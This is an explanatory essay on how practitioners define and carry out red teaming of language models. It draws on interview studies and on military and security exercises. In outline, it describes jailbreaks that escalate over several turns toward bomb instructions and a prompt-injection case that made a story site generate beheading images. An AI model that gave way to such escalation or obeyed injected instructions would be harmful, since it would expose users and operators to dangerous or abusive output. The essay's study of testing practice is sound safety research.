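# How practitioners understand red teaming for generative AI

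## What is red teaming for language models, and who has been asked about it?

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of the people responsible for it, to find its weaknesses before an enemy exploits them or an accident exposes them. The term began in military war games, where the red team played the enemy, and people in computer security later borrowed it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "red teaming" has also become the common name for trying to make a language model produce output that its developer does not want. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text a user gives it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model adapted for conversation.

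A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone build a bomb might first ask it directly. The chatbot refuses because its developer expected such requests and, after the model's initial training on text, trained it further to turn them down. This later stage is called safety training. The tester then starts again with an innocent question and works toward the bomb in small steps over several messages, without ever naming the purpose. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed a researcher who studies this pattern, and whose work showed that a model can refuse the direct question and still give detailed instructions at the end of a longer conversation. An input written to make a model produce what its developer tried to prevent is called an adversarial prompt. When such a prompt, or a whole conversation, gets the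 model to do what safety training should have made it refuse, the result is called a jailbreak.

Language models are often built into other people's products, which allows another kind of attack, called prompt injection. The product's maker writes standing instructions for the model, and the software combines them with the user's text into a single piece of text. Nothing in that text reliably marks which part the model should obey, so if the user's part contains instructions, the model may follow them. One person interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) had seen a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories on request. He explained the attack to the people who had shown him the site, and when they tried it, the site produced pictures of people being beheaded.

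Someone then has to decide whether an attack worked. With one conversation, the tester reads the reply. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had helped run a competition with more than two million interactions, far more than the organisers could pay anyone to read. At that scale, testers use an automated judge, which may be a plain search for harmful words, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a second language model with grading instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge, or another scoring rule, counts as successes.

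A reply to the bomb question might open with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway, or it might immediately give made-up instructions that would never work. The judge has to count each reply as either a successful attack or a failed one. Practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about both cases and found neither easy to classify. Depending on the scoring rule, made-up instructions can raise the attack success rate as much as working ones, although a tester might well not consider them a discovery at all. The rate may therefore not measure what practitioners mean by success.

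### The interview studies

Interviews can show how practitioners understand red teaming, but the field does not agree on who counts as a practitioner. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a working definition of red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. The same paper reports a lack of consensus on the scope and structure of the work and on how to assess it. People who post jailbreaks on Twitter in their spare time have neither a controlled environment nor the developer's collaboration, yet they did a good deal of the early work, and model developers drew on their collections of attacks. "Practitioner" can therefore mean an employee, contractor, academic or hobbyist, and each interview study had to choose which of them to include.

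Inie and colleagues focused on hobbyists, though not exclusively. They conducted their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. They first contacted the most visible participants in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, then ended each interview by asking who else might have something interesting to tell them. This is snowball sampling, the usual method when a group has no membership list. They recorded 28 interviews, totaling 1,603 minutes of video, or a little under an hour per person. The job titles range from research scientist and penetration tester (someone firms hire to look for ways into their computer systems) to artist, game designer and "inventory at a weed farm". The employers named include Microsoft, Google and several universities. Participants did not have to call themselves red teamers to be included, because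 the researchers settled on that term only during the analysis.

The study used grounded theory, in which researchers build an account of an activity from what people tell them, rather than starting from a hypothesis and counting answers as in a survey. They first tag every passage in the transcripts that seems to matter (open coding). They then group the tags and work out how the groups relate, asking what leads people to do the activity, how they do it, what circumstances shape their choices and what results (axial coding). Finally, they organize the categories around one central phenomenon (selective coding). The analysis begins while interviews are still under way, so that early interviews can shape later ones. In this study, because of the first interview, the researchers asked everyone afterwards for a live demonstration on a shared screen. Interviewing stops at saturation, when new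 conversations no longer add much to the categories or challenge them.

In the first pass, the researchers used 265 tags to label more than 2,000 passages, then grouped the tags into 16 categories. Two of them coded the first three transcripts together, then invited one of those three interviewees to become a third coder because they valued his knowledge of the wider social questions. He probably helped them understand jargon and jokes that an outsider would miss, but his views also shaped both the data and the analysis. The first author coded the last 13 transcripts alone, so nobody independently checked that coding. These weaknesses seem tolerable in a study meant to discover what sorts of motive and method exist, but they would be serious in one meant to measure how common they are.

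*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, covers a different group of people. The research institute Data & Society published it in 2025 with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The researchers spoke to 26 people, all but one between August and December 2023, and found them through their own networks and then through referrals from participants. They included company staff who worked on AI safety or cybersecurity, government advisers, academics, contracted red teamers and three community college students who had taken part in a public red-teaming challenge at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The researchers also attended that event and two others, an expert session on election misinformation and a community event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, so they could compare some of what people told them with what they had seen people do. They say they did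 not aim for a statistically representative sample.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people working in China about red teaming in the workplace. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then through referrals from participants. Some tested their own employer's products, in fields as varied as fashion, school education and psychological therapy. Two worked for outside firms that sell red teaming, and five researched it at universities. One was a product manager and one a specialist in risk and crisis management. More than half had done the work for less than a year. The interviews covered their daily routine, tools, relations with colleagues and the effect of looking at harmful material.

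Several counts in that paper add up to 15, although 17 people were interviewed. The reason seems to be that the first two interviews were used to improve the questions, and the paper treats the remaining 15 as the formal study. The reported ages support this, because the range of 20 to 35 and the average of 26 match the table of participants only if the first two, aged 19 and 20, are left out. So when Ren and colleagues report that 11 of 15 people held some view, the two people missing from the total are the pilot interviewees, not people who failed to answer. Quotations from those two would still count as coming from the 17.

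Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed people who had built or reused red-teaming datasets, which are stored collections of adversarial prompts or conversations that other people can run against their own models. They searched for these datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and on Papers with Code, which linked research papers to their software, and found 107 possible interviewees. They ranked them by downloads, stars users had given the code, and citations, then invited the top 76. Twenty-two accepted, of whom twelve had built datasets and ten had reused other people's. All 22 had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, and the rest included a postdoc, two research engineers, an entrepreneur, an undergraduate and a high-school student. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and two researchers attended all of them.

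This is the only one of the four studies that began from something like a list, so only here can we get a rough idea of who declined. Three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part (19 per cent), compared with 19 of the other 60 (32 per cent). The numbers are small, but one would expect the lower rate among people from industry.

These four studies cover the widest range of practitioners, and they examine the meaning and purpose of red teaming as well as its techniques. There is other work too. Inie and colleagues mention a user study by Yu and others in which 92 people of varied backgrounds were asked to attempt jailbreaks, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues draw on work by Zhang and others with the data workers who curate adversarial prompts.

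### Who is missing

These studies include few employees of the companies that build the leading models. Inie and colleagues interviewed some professional red teamers but do not say how many, and they note that formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time. Ren and colleagues mostly present the Chinese companies in their study as makers of applications, such as a shopping platform, a virtual fitting room and a therapy service. Singh and colleagues label at least a third of their interviewees "industry" and give little other detail, so readers cannot tell whether these people work for a model developer or for a firm that buys its models.

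*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) fills part of the gap. In it, Microsoft's own red team describes its work on more than 100 of the company's products, explains its threat model (who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what needs protecting) and draws eight lessons. None of the interview studies covers nearly as much professional testing. But the testers chose the cases themselves and wrote them up under their employer's name. To their credit, they acknowledge a "healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red teaming works. Still, an anonymous interviewee told Ren and colleagues about a manager who wanted the testers to go easy, and a company paper is unlikely to include that kind of complaint.

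Women are scarce in these studies too. Inie and colleagues approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and four agreed to talk. Ren and colleagues had two women among their 17 participants. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues don't list gender in their participant table. Inie and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to their sampling and partly to who wanted to be interviewed. They also suggest, as a guess for others to test, that the tinkering character of the hobby attracted fewer women to begin with. Ren and colleagues point to the Chinese technology industry as a whole. The imbalance may matter little for a study of prompt-writing tricks, but it matters a lot for a study of who ends up having to look at generated pornography. Ren and colleagues' account of that work rests heavily on one woman at one company.

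The people who grade and label harmful output in bulk hardly appear in these interviews. The same woman mentioned a very large outside team contracted only for compliance review, but she was speaking as the client. Such labels help train automated tools, yet the interviews can't show whether the labelers disagree with the researchers about what counts as harmful.

The studies also excluded some kinds of work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues left out projects on images, mathematics, code generation and security exploits to concentrate on natural language. Ren and colleagues turned away two people who tested AI systems in textile manufacturing because they did not count faulty cloth as a harm to the AI's users. Both choices are reasonable for the researchers' questions, but they tilt the samples towards people who think of a failure as objectionable text, and away from those who think of it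 as a stolen password or a machine doing the wrong thing. When practitioners in these papers describe red teaming as a matter of harmful content, that may partly reflect how they were selected.

Something similar may be true of the interviewers. Alvarado Garcia and her co-authors all trained in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and are affected by computers, and they say this shaped their questions. Ren and colleagues published in a journal of the same discipline. Researchers in this field look for tests that ignore the user's circumstances and are good at noticing them. Security engineers interviewing the same people would presumably have found different themes.

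### Confidentiality, age and counting

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues explain that they chose interviews partly because they could not observe red teaming directly. Companies do it under confidentiality agreements, and academics keep their projects quiet until publication. Interviews get around this, but they rely on what people report about themselves. To discourage participants from tidying up their memories, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read each participant's papers and dataset descriptions beforehand and based their questions on them. The live demonstrations in Inie and colleagues served a similar purpose. Neither method helps much with work that nobody outside the company has seen, because the interviewee's account is the only evidence available.

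To protect participants' anonymity, Inie and colleagues list employers and job titles separately and in different orders, so that readers can't match them. They also omit the participant number from one long quotation about professional practice, because it would show who belonged to a professional team. These precautions are proper, but they mean that readers have to rely on the researchers' summary to know whether professionals and hobbyists in the sample gave different answers.

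The first interviews are nearly four years old and covered ChatGPT in its first weeks, along with GPT-3 and a few other models of the time. Inie and colleagues argue that the interviews are still relevant because they uncovered ways of thinking and strategies, which change more slowly than particular techniques. This is convincing for curiosity, play and the pleasure of outwitting a machine. It is less convincing for anything that depends on how companies organise the work, because most of that organisation has developed since then.

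Publication dates can also make the interviews seem more recent than they are. The paper by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues appeared in April 2026, but one interviewee says that red teaming for language models has existed for only about a year and a half, since ChatGPT, which would date his interview to around 2024. Almost all the interviews in Singh and colleagues are from 2023. The interviews therefore provide limited and dated evidence about current practice inside the large developers.

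The 22 people in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study are too few, and were recruited too selectively, to show how common a practice is. Three of them, or about 14 per cent, worked on multi-turn conversations (testing over a whole exchange rather than one prompt and one reply). Even if the 22 had been drawn at random from all dataset builders, the 95 per cent interval for the true share would run from about 3 to 35 per cent. They were instead recruited from the top of a popularity ranking, and at least two thirds of those approached declined or never replied. Snowball samples have another bias, because people recommend people they know, who tend to share their habits and vocabulary.

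Inie and colleagues mostly avoid exact counts. They write "most" for more than 14 of their 28 participants, "many" or "several" for seven to 13, "some" for four to six and "few" for two or three. They stress that these words cover only what participants expressed, since nobody can measure how many thought it. They are as interested in unusual answers as in common ones, because even an approach that only one practitioner takes is a way of doing the work. Their sample may have been closer to a census than they claim. One participant estimated that the active community was at most a dozen people on Twitter, and if he was even roughly right, the 28 interviews covered a large part of it. But that was an early community, and nobody has a comparable estimate for the far larger number of people who do the work today.

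Samples like these can establish that practitioners draw a distinction, for instance between a reply that breaks the rules and a reply that would help someone do harm. They can also show how people came to draw it and what they do about it. They can't measure how widespread it is, though agreement across groups offers partial evidence. The four groups were recruited in different ways: through Twitter in the winter of 2022, public events and professional networks in America, workplaces in China, and the download rankings of Hugging Face. If the same complaint turns up in all of them, it is hard to attribute to the recruiting, so that agreement deserves more weight than any fraction out of 15, 22 or 28.

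## What did red teaming mean in the military and in computer security?

Red teaming takes its name from American war games of the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. In September 1964 the Pentagon staged one of these games, Sigma II-64, about the war then starting in Vietnam. President Johnson's national security adviser and the head of the air force played for Blue, and a Defense Department official played Ho Chi Minh for Red. A third group, Control, umpired and ruled out Chinese troops for Red and nuclear weapons for Blue. Blue bombed North Vietnam more and more heavily, while Red shelled American airfields, kept sending men south and tried to sway world opinion. The game undercut the belief that the United States could win by gradually increasing the bombing, but within a year the government was trying that strategy.

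Red's players had found a serious flaw in the plan, but their finding made no difference. Red teams have had trouble ever since with umpires who limit what they may do and leaders who ignore what they find.

The US military practised red teaming before it had that name. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, describes early examples in its 2003 report to the US Secretary of Defense, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Naval War College used games to work out what aircraft carriers could do on their own, and the results influenced which ships the navy bought. In the early 1970s, the navy set up a permanent programme to look for ways in which the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The programme later took on terrorism and security in port. About twenty years after it began, missile-defence officials started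 asking small groups of young officers and civilians to design devices that could defeat American defences. The group members had recent engineering degrees and no access to secret information. They often built the devices, and several worked in flight tests. The Board could not tell whether this work had much effect on the missile-defence programme.

By 1997 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had a red team that attacked the military's own computers.

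### One name for three activities

The name now covered three different kinds of work. The first is playing an adversary, as the officials in Sigma II-64 did, to learn how a thinking opponent would respond. The second is challenging the assumptions behind a plan, which doesn't require anyone to play the enemy. In 1998, a commission under Donald Rumsfeld reviewed the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the threat from foreign missiles. The third is breaking into a computer network or a guarded building to find out whether an intruder could.

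These activities overlap. Someone breaking into a network may imitate a particular foreign intelligence service, or may use any weakness they find. But success means something different in each activity. Someone playing the enemy has to be realistic, a critic of a plan has to make a sound argument, and an intruder has to gain access.

The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of red teaming best fits the role of critic. Its *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help someone "make a better-informed decision or produce a more robust product". The definition doesn't mention an enemy or an attack. The Ministry calls a group that takes on the enemy's point of view a "red cell", and warns that people often confuse red cells with red teams.

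The Defense Science Board deliberately took a wider view of red teaming. On its account, an organisation sets up a red team to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions, and this deliberate challenge distinguishes red teaming from other management tools. The Board counted people who play the enemy, people who attack computer systems, devil's advocates and even some advisory boards as red teams. Its view is an advisory committee's, not official American doctrine, but it comes from people who had looked at how the military used red teams in practice.

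Both definitions describe challenging an organisation for its own benefit. They differ on role-play. The Board would call the red sides in the two exercises described below red teams, while the Ministry would call them red cells. The definitions also differ on independence. The Ministry's includes the word, but the 2021 handbook then moves away from separate teams, which take time and money to form, toward a "red team mindset" that people apply to their own everyday work. People who question their own plans may well think more clearly, but they are not really independent of those plans. The Ministry still recommends a separate team for complex problems.

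The Board thought a red team could be too independent as well as too dependent. A team that depends on the programme it examines may start looking for the answer its sponsor wants, while one that stays too far away becomes what the Board called "just another sideline critic" and can be ignored. The navy's red-teaming programme for submarines lasted for decades partly because its staff had access to the details of the submarines, were free to criticise, and could speak directly to a senior official who did not run the submarine programme and could order changes.

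### How a security exercise runs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a criminal could steal its patients' records. Its managers and the red team first agree on an objective, such as copying a dummy record planted in the database. An objective is useful if it is clear whether the team has met it, so "find some problems" is too vague.

Next they write a threat model, which describes the attacker. A criminal gang may have money and patience but no staff pass, while a resentful employee has a pass and perhaps little technical skill. The choice of attacker determines which attacks are realistic and which findings matter, so the threat model has worked if people who know the hospital's likely enemies recognise the attacker it describes. Some military red teams deliberately skip this step. The Defense Science Board describes teams that look for anything physically and technically possible,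 whether or not a known adversary has thought of it.

The rules of engagement put certain things off limits, such as a hospital's life-support machines. They also specify how much damage the team may do to locks and doors and whom to call if something goes wrong. Testers who enter buildings often carry a letter of authorisation in case they are caught. A few managers, sometimes called the white team, know about the exercise and referee it. Good rules keep patients safe but still allow an attack that a criminal might make. These aims conflict, so the team should list every restriction in its report. The hospital needs to know if a defence held only because the rules protected it.

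The attack begins with reconnaissance, for example reading job advertisements that mention which software the hospital uses. The team then looks for a way in, perhaps by sending an email that tricks a receptionist into giving up a password. It searches the receptionist's computer for other passwords, uses those to reach another machine, and works its way toward the database. If it copies the dummy record, it has demonstrated a complete route. The exercise also succeeds if the hospital's defenders, the blue team, notice the intruders and throw them out, because this shows that the monitoring works against this kind of attack. The team wants to avoid an attack that fails for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

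The red team keeps a record of what it did, when, on which machine and with what effect. The defenders can compare this with their own logs to see what they missed and how long they took to notice the rest. The record is detailed enough if another tester could repeat the attack from it.

The red team then writes a report describing its route, the weaknesses along it, the harm an intruder could have done and some suggested repairs. The report succeeds if someone with authority acts differently because of it. The air force's red team measured its own success this way, counting cases where its findings had altered a development plan or a purchase. By that standard, breaking in is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

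The hospital's engineers then make the repairs, and the red team tries the same route again. The first break-in was useful, but now everyone wants the attack to fail, because another break-in by the same route would mean that the repair did not work.

A penetration test uses many of the same techniques as a red-team exercise, but for a narrower purpose. The testers agree with the client on a system, look for as many exploitable flaws in it as they can find in the time, and report them. The client's staff know about the test. In a red-team exercise the defenders get no warning, and the team may combine computer intrusion with physical entry and deception, because the exercise tests whether the organisation as a whole would notice and respond. Penetration testers have done well if they find many flaws, even if none leads anywhere important, whereas a red team meets its objective by finding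 one usable route and may never look for other flaws.

People who worked on military networks made a similar distinction early on. The Defense Science Board's *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001), a discussion paper, lists vulnerability assessments, vulnerability evaluations and red teaming as separate activities. The distinction is less firm in commercial use. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Definition*, drawn up with the British security industry, clients who assume that red teaming is "better" than penetration testing may not ask for what they need. A hospital that already knows its servers lack years of updates would probably learn more from a penetration test, which is cheaper.

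### Eligible Receiver 97

The American Joint Staff ran Eligible Receiver 97 from 9 to 13 June 1997, without advance notice to the military commands. The official briefing slides, *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, list the aims of the exercise programme as improving crisis planning, command relationships, communications and cooperation with other federal agencies. These aims concern the government's ability to respond, which the NSA's red team tested by breaking into computers.

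The red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces that wanted to make the United States change its policies toward their countries. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) draws on declassified documents and an earlier history to divide the exercise into three phases. The first was an attack on civilian infrastructure, especially power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight cities. The second targeted military telephones, faxes and computers so that generals could not see what was happening. The third involved mock hostage-taking and the staged hijacking of a real ship. *National Pride*, a set of Joint Chiefs of Staff slides from inside the game, describes North Korea and Iran as "probably cooperating" and moving from civil to military targets.

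The team used ordinary equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet. Martelle credits it with showing that it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks. It actually broke into Defense Department networks and seriously degraded military command and control. The team's chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, later recalled that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that the team had used only about 30 per cent of what it had.

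Some caution about that figure is warranted because Abernethy was describing his own team's success in an edited official video, and he and the team's leader spent years campaigning to have the story declassified. Censors have blacked out most of the official slides, including the account of what happened, so an outside reader cannot count the systems the team entered or check how it got in.

The readable slides mostly cover what came next, which closely matches the later steps of a security exercise. The NSA had passed about 80 per cent of its list of vulnerabilities to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which looked after the military's networks, and expected to finish the list by 1 August. Technical briefings and assistance visits to the commands began on 23 June, ten days after the exercise ended. The Joint Staff planned to test the recommended fixes in later exercises, and according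 to one slide, red teams would check that they worked. The slides can't show how many of these plans were carried out.

Some of the findings had nothing to do with software. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps reported that people found it hard to tell a crime from a military attack, and so could not decide whether the police or the armed forces should respond. The exercise revealed this problem, which a list of flaws in individual computers would not have included, because it also tested the people who had to make the decision.

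Within months of Eligible Receiver, real intruders broke into military computers in an incident known as Solar Sunrise. A briefing from the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the intrusions "confirmed" the exercise's findings, and noted that the military still had no effective warning system and had not settled the legal issues. In December 1998 the Defense Department created its first joint command for defending computer networks, which eventually became US Cyber Command. Martelle traces the command's creation directly to the exercise, though the real intrusions must have helped.

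### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress ordered the war game Millennium Challenge 2002, and US Joint Forces Command ran it to assess new ideas about fighting quickly with superior information. It took two years to prepare, cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members. The game was set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, led a red side of 90 people against a blue side of 350. Red played an unnamed country that most participants took to be Iraq or Iran. Beforehand, General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, promised "free play" and said that Red could win.

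Blue opened with an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes an attack by missiles launched from land, merchant ships and low-flying, radio-silent aircraft, and by swarms of speedboats full of explosives. It overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper remembered the attack taking five or ten minutes.

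In the usual version, which Zenko also gives, Kernan told the umpires to refloat the ships. Van Riper writes in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had assessed the damage, but the umpires overrode him and decided that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they worked backwards from the smallest fleet with which Blue could continue.

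Van Riper also reports that an error in the simulation favoured his own side by preventing Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer recalculated the result without any hits from air-launched missiles, only one more ship survived, the cruiser Antietam. The error therefore does not explain Blue's defeat, although the recalculation rests on one expert's judgement.

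Kernan had a practical reason to continue the game. Real troops were waiting to practise a landing and had only a 36-hour window to do it. Stopping would have wasted their time and left most of the new ideas untried. He also told Van Riper that Red was "playing out of character" and that a real enemy would never have attacked like that. Nobody could settle this argument because the exercise had no officially named enemy.

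The later restrictions are harder to defend. The umpires forbade Red to shoot at Blue's transport aircraft and ordered it to leave its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Zenko describes a rule that stopped both sides from attacking at night, but the messages that Van Riper reproduces show that the rule changed repeatedly. By 29 July, the version for land forces stopped Red from starting a fight but allowed Blue to. The same day, the exercise's director began sending orders to Red's chief of staff instead of Van Riper, who gave up command. Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

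Van Riper was not a neutral witness, since he had distrusted the new ideas from the start and set out to beat them. But his report goes through the restrictions one at a time and rates several as unimportant, including the changing night rules, which suggests he wanted to do more than complain. His opponents also eventually conceded the main point. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts so far, yet Zenko quotes the same report as admitting that the umpires constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". The Defense Science Board judged the exercise more a demonstration than an experiment.

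Kernan's decision to restart the game was reasonable, but officials had no good grounds for telling the press that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. Blue's final victory was no evidence for the concepts, because the umpires had arranged it. The Board's report includes an older case of the same mistake. In 1942 the Japanese navy war-gamed its plan to attack Midway, and the admiral in charge overrode the umpires' rulings when they went against Japan. During those games someone asked how the Japanese carriers would react if American carriers appeared on their flank. Nobody had a real answer, and American carriers did appear there a month later.

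Whether Millennium Challenge succeeded as red teaming depends on who was supposed to learn from it. Blue's commander, General B. B. Bell, admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy" and estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and heard nothing back. The public learned of the dispute because someone leaked one of his emails to the *Army Times*. A request to declassify the report took eleven years and produced only a partial release (National Security Archive, 2024). The Defense Science Board reasonably lists leaks among the things that ruin a red team, because leaders stop trusting it, but this assumes that leaders read the team's report in the first place.

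### Features to look for

No single definition or exercise here has all of the following features, and a red team that only criticises a plan may not need a named adversary. Readers can still use these features, which come from military and security practice, to judge other work called red teaming, including tests of chatbots.

- Independence: the people responsible for the target can't take over the attack or decide what it found.
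- A named adversary: the team has written down whose aims and resources it is imitating, so that others can dispute whether an attack was realistic.
- A bounded objective: everyone can tell whether the team reached it, and knows what was off limits.
- A whole system as the target: the test takes in the people, procedures and defences around a component as well as the component itself.
- A duty to report: the findings, along with any restrictions on the test, go to someone who can order repairs.

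## How do people who red team language models define their task?

Few of the people who attacked language models in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release called it red teaming. When Inie and colleagues asked 28 of them what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering", which usually means wording a request so that a model answers it well. Four said "red teaming", four "prompt injection", three "gaming", three "hacking" or "prompt hacking", two "jailbreaking" and two "exploitation of models". Participants often gave more than one name, and they gave at least 18 others, including "fairness evaluation" and "spellcasting". One answered with a picture they had made, *Promptmancer*, in which a skull-faced figure moves abstract shapes around a wall without touching them.

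Some of these names describe different jobs. Someone evaluating fairness wants to know whether a model treats groups of people differently, while someone casting spells may just want to see what happens. One participant said that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, and red teaming means getting it to do something that you want and its creators don't. On this view, you can't tell from a prompt alone whether its author is red teaming. You also need to know what the developer wanted, and outsiders often have to guess this from the chatbot's refusals.

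Inie and colleagues chose the term "red teaming" themselves. They rejected "prompt engineering" because it leaves out the adversarial part and suggests more planning than most participants did. One participant compared his work to "hacking at something with a machete". The same objection about planning applies to "red teaming". Military and security red teams normally agree on an objective before they start, and Inie and colleagues report a consensus that red teaming needs a target goal, but they describe their participants' tinkering as generally open-ended. The name is defensible for work done with friendly intentions that looks hostile, but the researchers' choice of it isn't evidence that early jailbreakers thought of themselves as a red team.

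### Five characteristics

Inie and colleagues defend the name by listing five characteristics they found in the interviews. The activity is limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual. It is also a team effort and requires an "alchemist mindset". The interviews support some of these characteristics much better than others.

The case for limit-seeking is the strongest, because it fits the distinction between what the user wants and what the creators want, and because the most common metaphors people use for the work are about barriers and limits. However, the researchers excluded ordinary uses of the models, such as one person's search for the perfect crunchy sweet potato fries recipe. They admit that the line between ordinary and adversarial use was often unclear, and that people learned about the models from both.

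Describing red teaming as "non-malicious" is more a part of the definition than a finding. No participant expressed a wish to harm people or break the law, but the researchers concede that a criminal would be unlikely to tell them. They also treat openness as part of the definition, so an attack people kept to themselves would not count. The definition needs some requirement of this kind because a red teamer and a criminal may type the same prompt.

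The word "manual" partly reflects what the researchers set out to study. They knew of automated attacks but say they were interested in people writing prompts by hand. One participant also reserved the term "AI red teaming" for the manual process, but a study of manual work can't show that red teaming in general is manual. Much of the work published since then is automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual. These figures cover published work, and a new algorithm is easier to publish than a set of handwritten prompts, so the manual share of actual practice may be larger.

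The "team" in "team effort" was mostly a loose online community. Participants borrowed and improved each other's prompts and were careful about credit. One was anxious to say that he had collected most of the examples in his well-known blog post from other people. Nobody assigned them an objective or waited for their report, but their findings did reach developers, who could read the same posts and fix the weaknesses. This is why the researchers include sharing in their working definition of red teaming. They define it as the semi-structured use of various techniques to deliberately produce adversarial content, with the results shared among peers to benefit model development and public knowledge. By that definition, someone who discovers a jailbreak and tells nobody has not been red teaming, and company testers whose findings stay confidential meet the definition only in part.

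The "alchemist mindset" means trying things without knowing why they work. The participant who explained it best called prompts spells and models demons because this stopped him from "believing your own hype" about what the models could do. Most participants kept no organized record of their prompts or the results, though many thought they should. The mindset describes many of these people, but a few worked quite differently. One scored models in a spreadsheet. Another described a process much more like an engineering test, which involved listing ten or twenty kinds of attack along one side of a grid and attributes such as race, gender and age along the other, then testing the combinations to see where a model failed most.

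NVIDIA has since adapted this account in *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which repeats the five characteristics but softens "manual" to allow for automated parts of the work, which it says are most useful for giving human testers insight. NVIDIA employs one of the study's three researchers, so its agreement is not independent support. It defines red teaming as the systematic testing of models, and of systems containing them, to find vulnerabilities and behaviours that threaten the systems running or using those models. The word "systematic" is surprising because the five characteristics include an alchemist mindset.

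NVIDIA then divides red teaming into two kinds. Security red teaming tests whether an attacker can access secrets, tamper with data or stop a service from working. Content-based red teaming tests whether someone can get a model to break a "behavior contract", which may be a written document or an unwritten expectation. Security specialists can judge the results of a security test, but the company wants lawyers, ethicists or similar experts to help judge the content. The division is useful, but the general definition fits only security red teaming, because a bigoted reply may not damage any computer system and the definition doesn't mention the people it harms. NVIDIA also advises testers to say which kind of red teaming they mean, because different audiences assume different things.

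The company sees the purpose of the work much as the hobbyists do. It writes that the goal is to explore what a model can do and "isn't to quantify security," and that a single failure proves that the failure is possible. It therefore values a new attack more than a repeatable one.

### Motives and metaphors

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. Curiosity could keep one of them going for an hour or two in what he called a trance. Another asked a model for a fight scene between two fictional characters, Tom Bombadil and Drax. When that failed, he had them discuss their feelings instead, and they ended up hugging. He had not got past the model's restriction, but he liked the result better than what he had first asked for.

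Others were worried. One man did not trust Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to control more powerful models. He wanted, in part, to embarrass the developer by showing the public that a clever opponent could make the existing models "break down immediately". Participants also had professional and social motives. Some did this for a living, one hoped to be hired to do it, and another was pleased that about 100,000 people had seen his tweet of a rap song rewritten in the style of Chaucer.

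The researchers distinguish these motives from goals, which are what people wanted to achieve in a particular session. Some played games, choosing a forbidden subject in advance and trying to make the model talk about it. Some wanted material to post online or use in art. Others wanted to discover risks, which the researchers sort into security holes, bias, toxic language and untruthfulness. Only this last goal closely resembles the purpose of a military or security red team, but it was not limited to professionals. Many people who did the work for fun also wanted to expose risks so that nobody would build them into later systems.

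The dataset builders and users studied by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had even more varied motives. One became interested after seeing Reddit posts of conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another wanted to check models against the European Union's AI Act, and a third entered a competition and turned it into a larger research project. Several cared most about fixing the weaknesses that red teaming exposed. One participant with a background in machine learning said he didn't much like the work because it was "all about rewriting prompts" and contributed little technically.

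Inie and colleagues also collected the metaphors people used for attacking a model. The most common was a fortress, with guards to bypass, walls to get around and back doors to find. The second most common was an object in space, which the attacker pushes in some direction, backs into a corner or knocks over. Some people described the model as a material to bend or break. Less common metaphors included a vehicle to steer, a deity to invoke and a captive to control. One participant who had talked about subjugating AI agents later asked the researchers not to attach his name to that data point.

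The researchers think the fortress metaphor supports their choice of "red teaming", since a red team looks for holes in a defence. This is reasonable but not very strong evidence. The researchers sorted the participants' phrases into categories themselves, sometimes very freely. They count one participant's "boundary crossing" under both fortress and landscape, and "explore its limit" under fortress although it mentions no walls. "Bypass" and "backdoor" are also ordinary terms in computer security, and a penetration tester can use them without thinking of a fortress.

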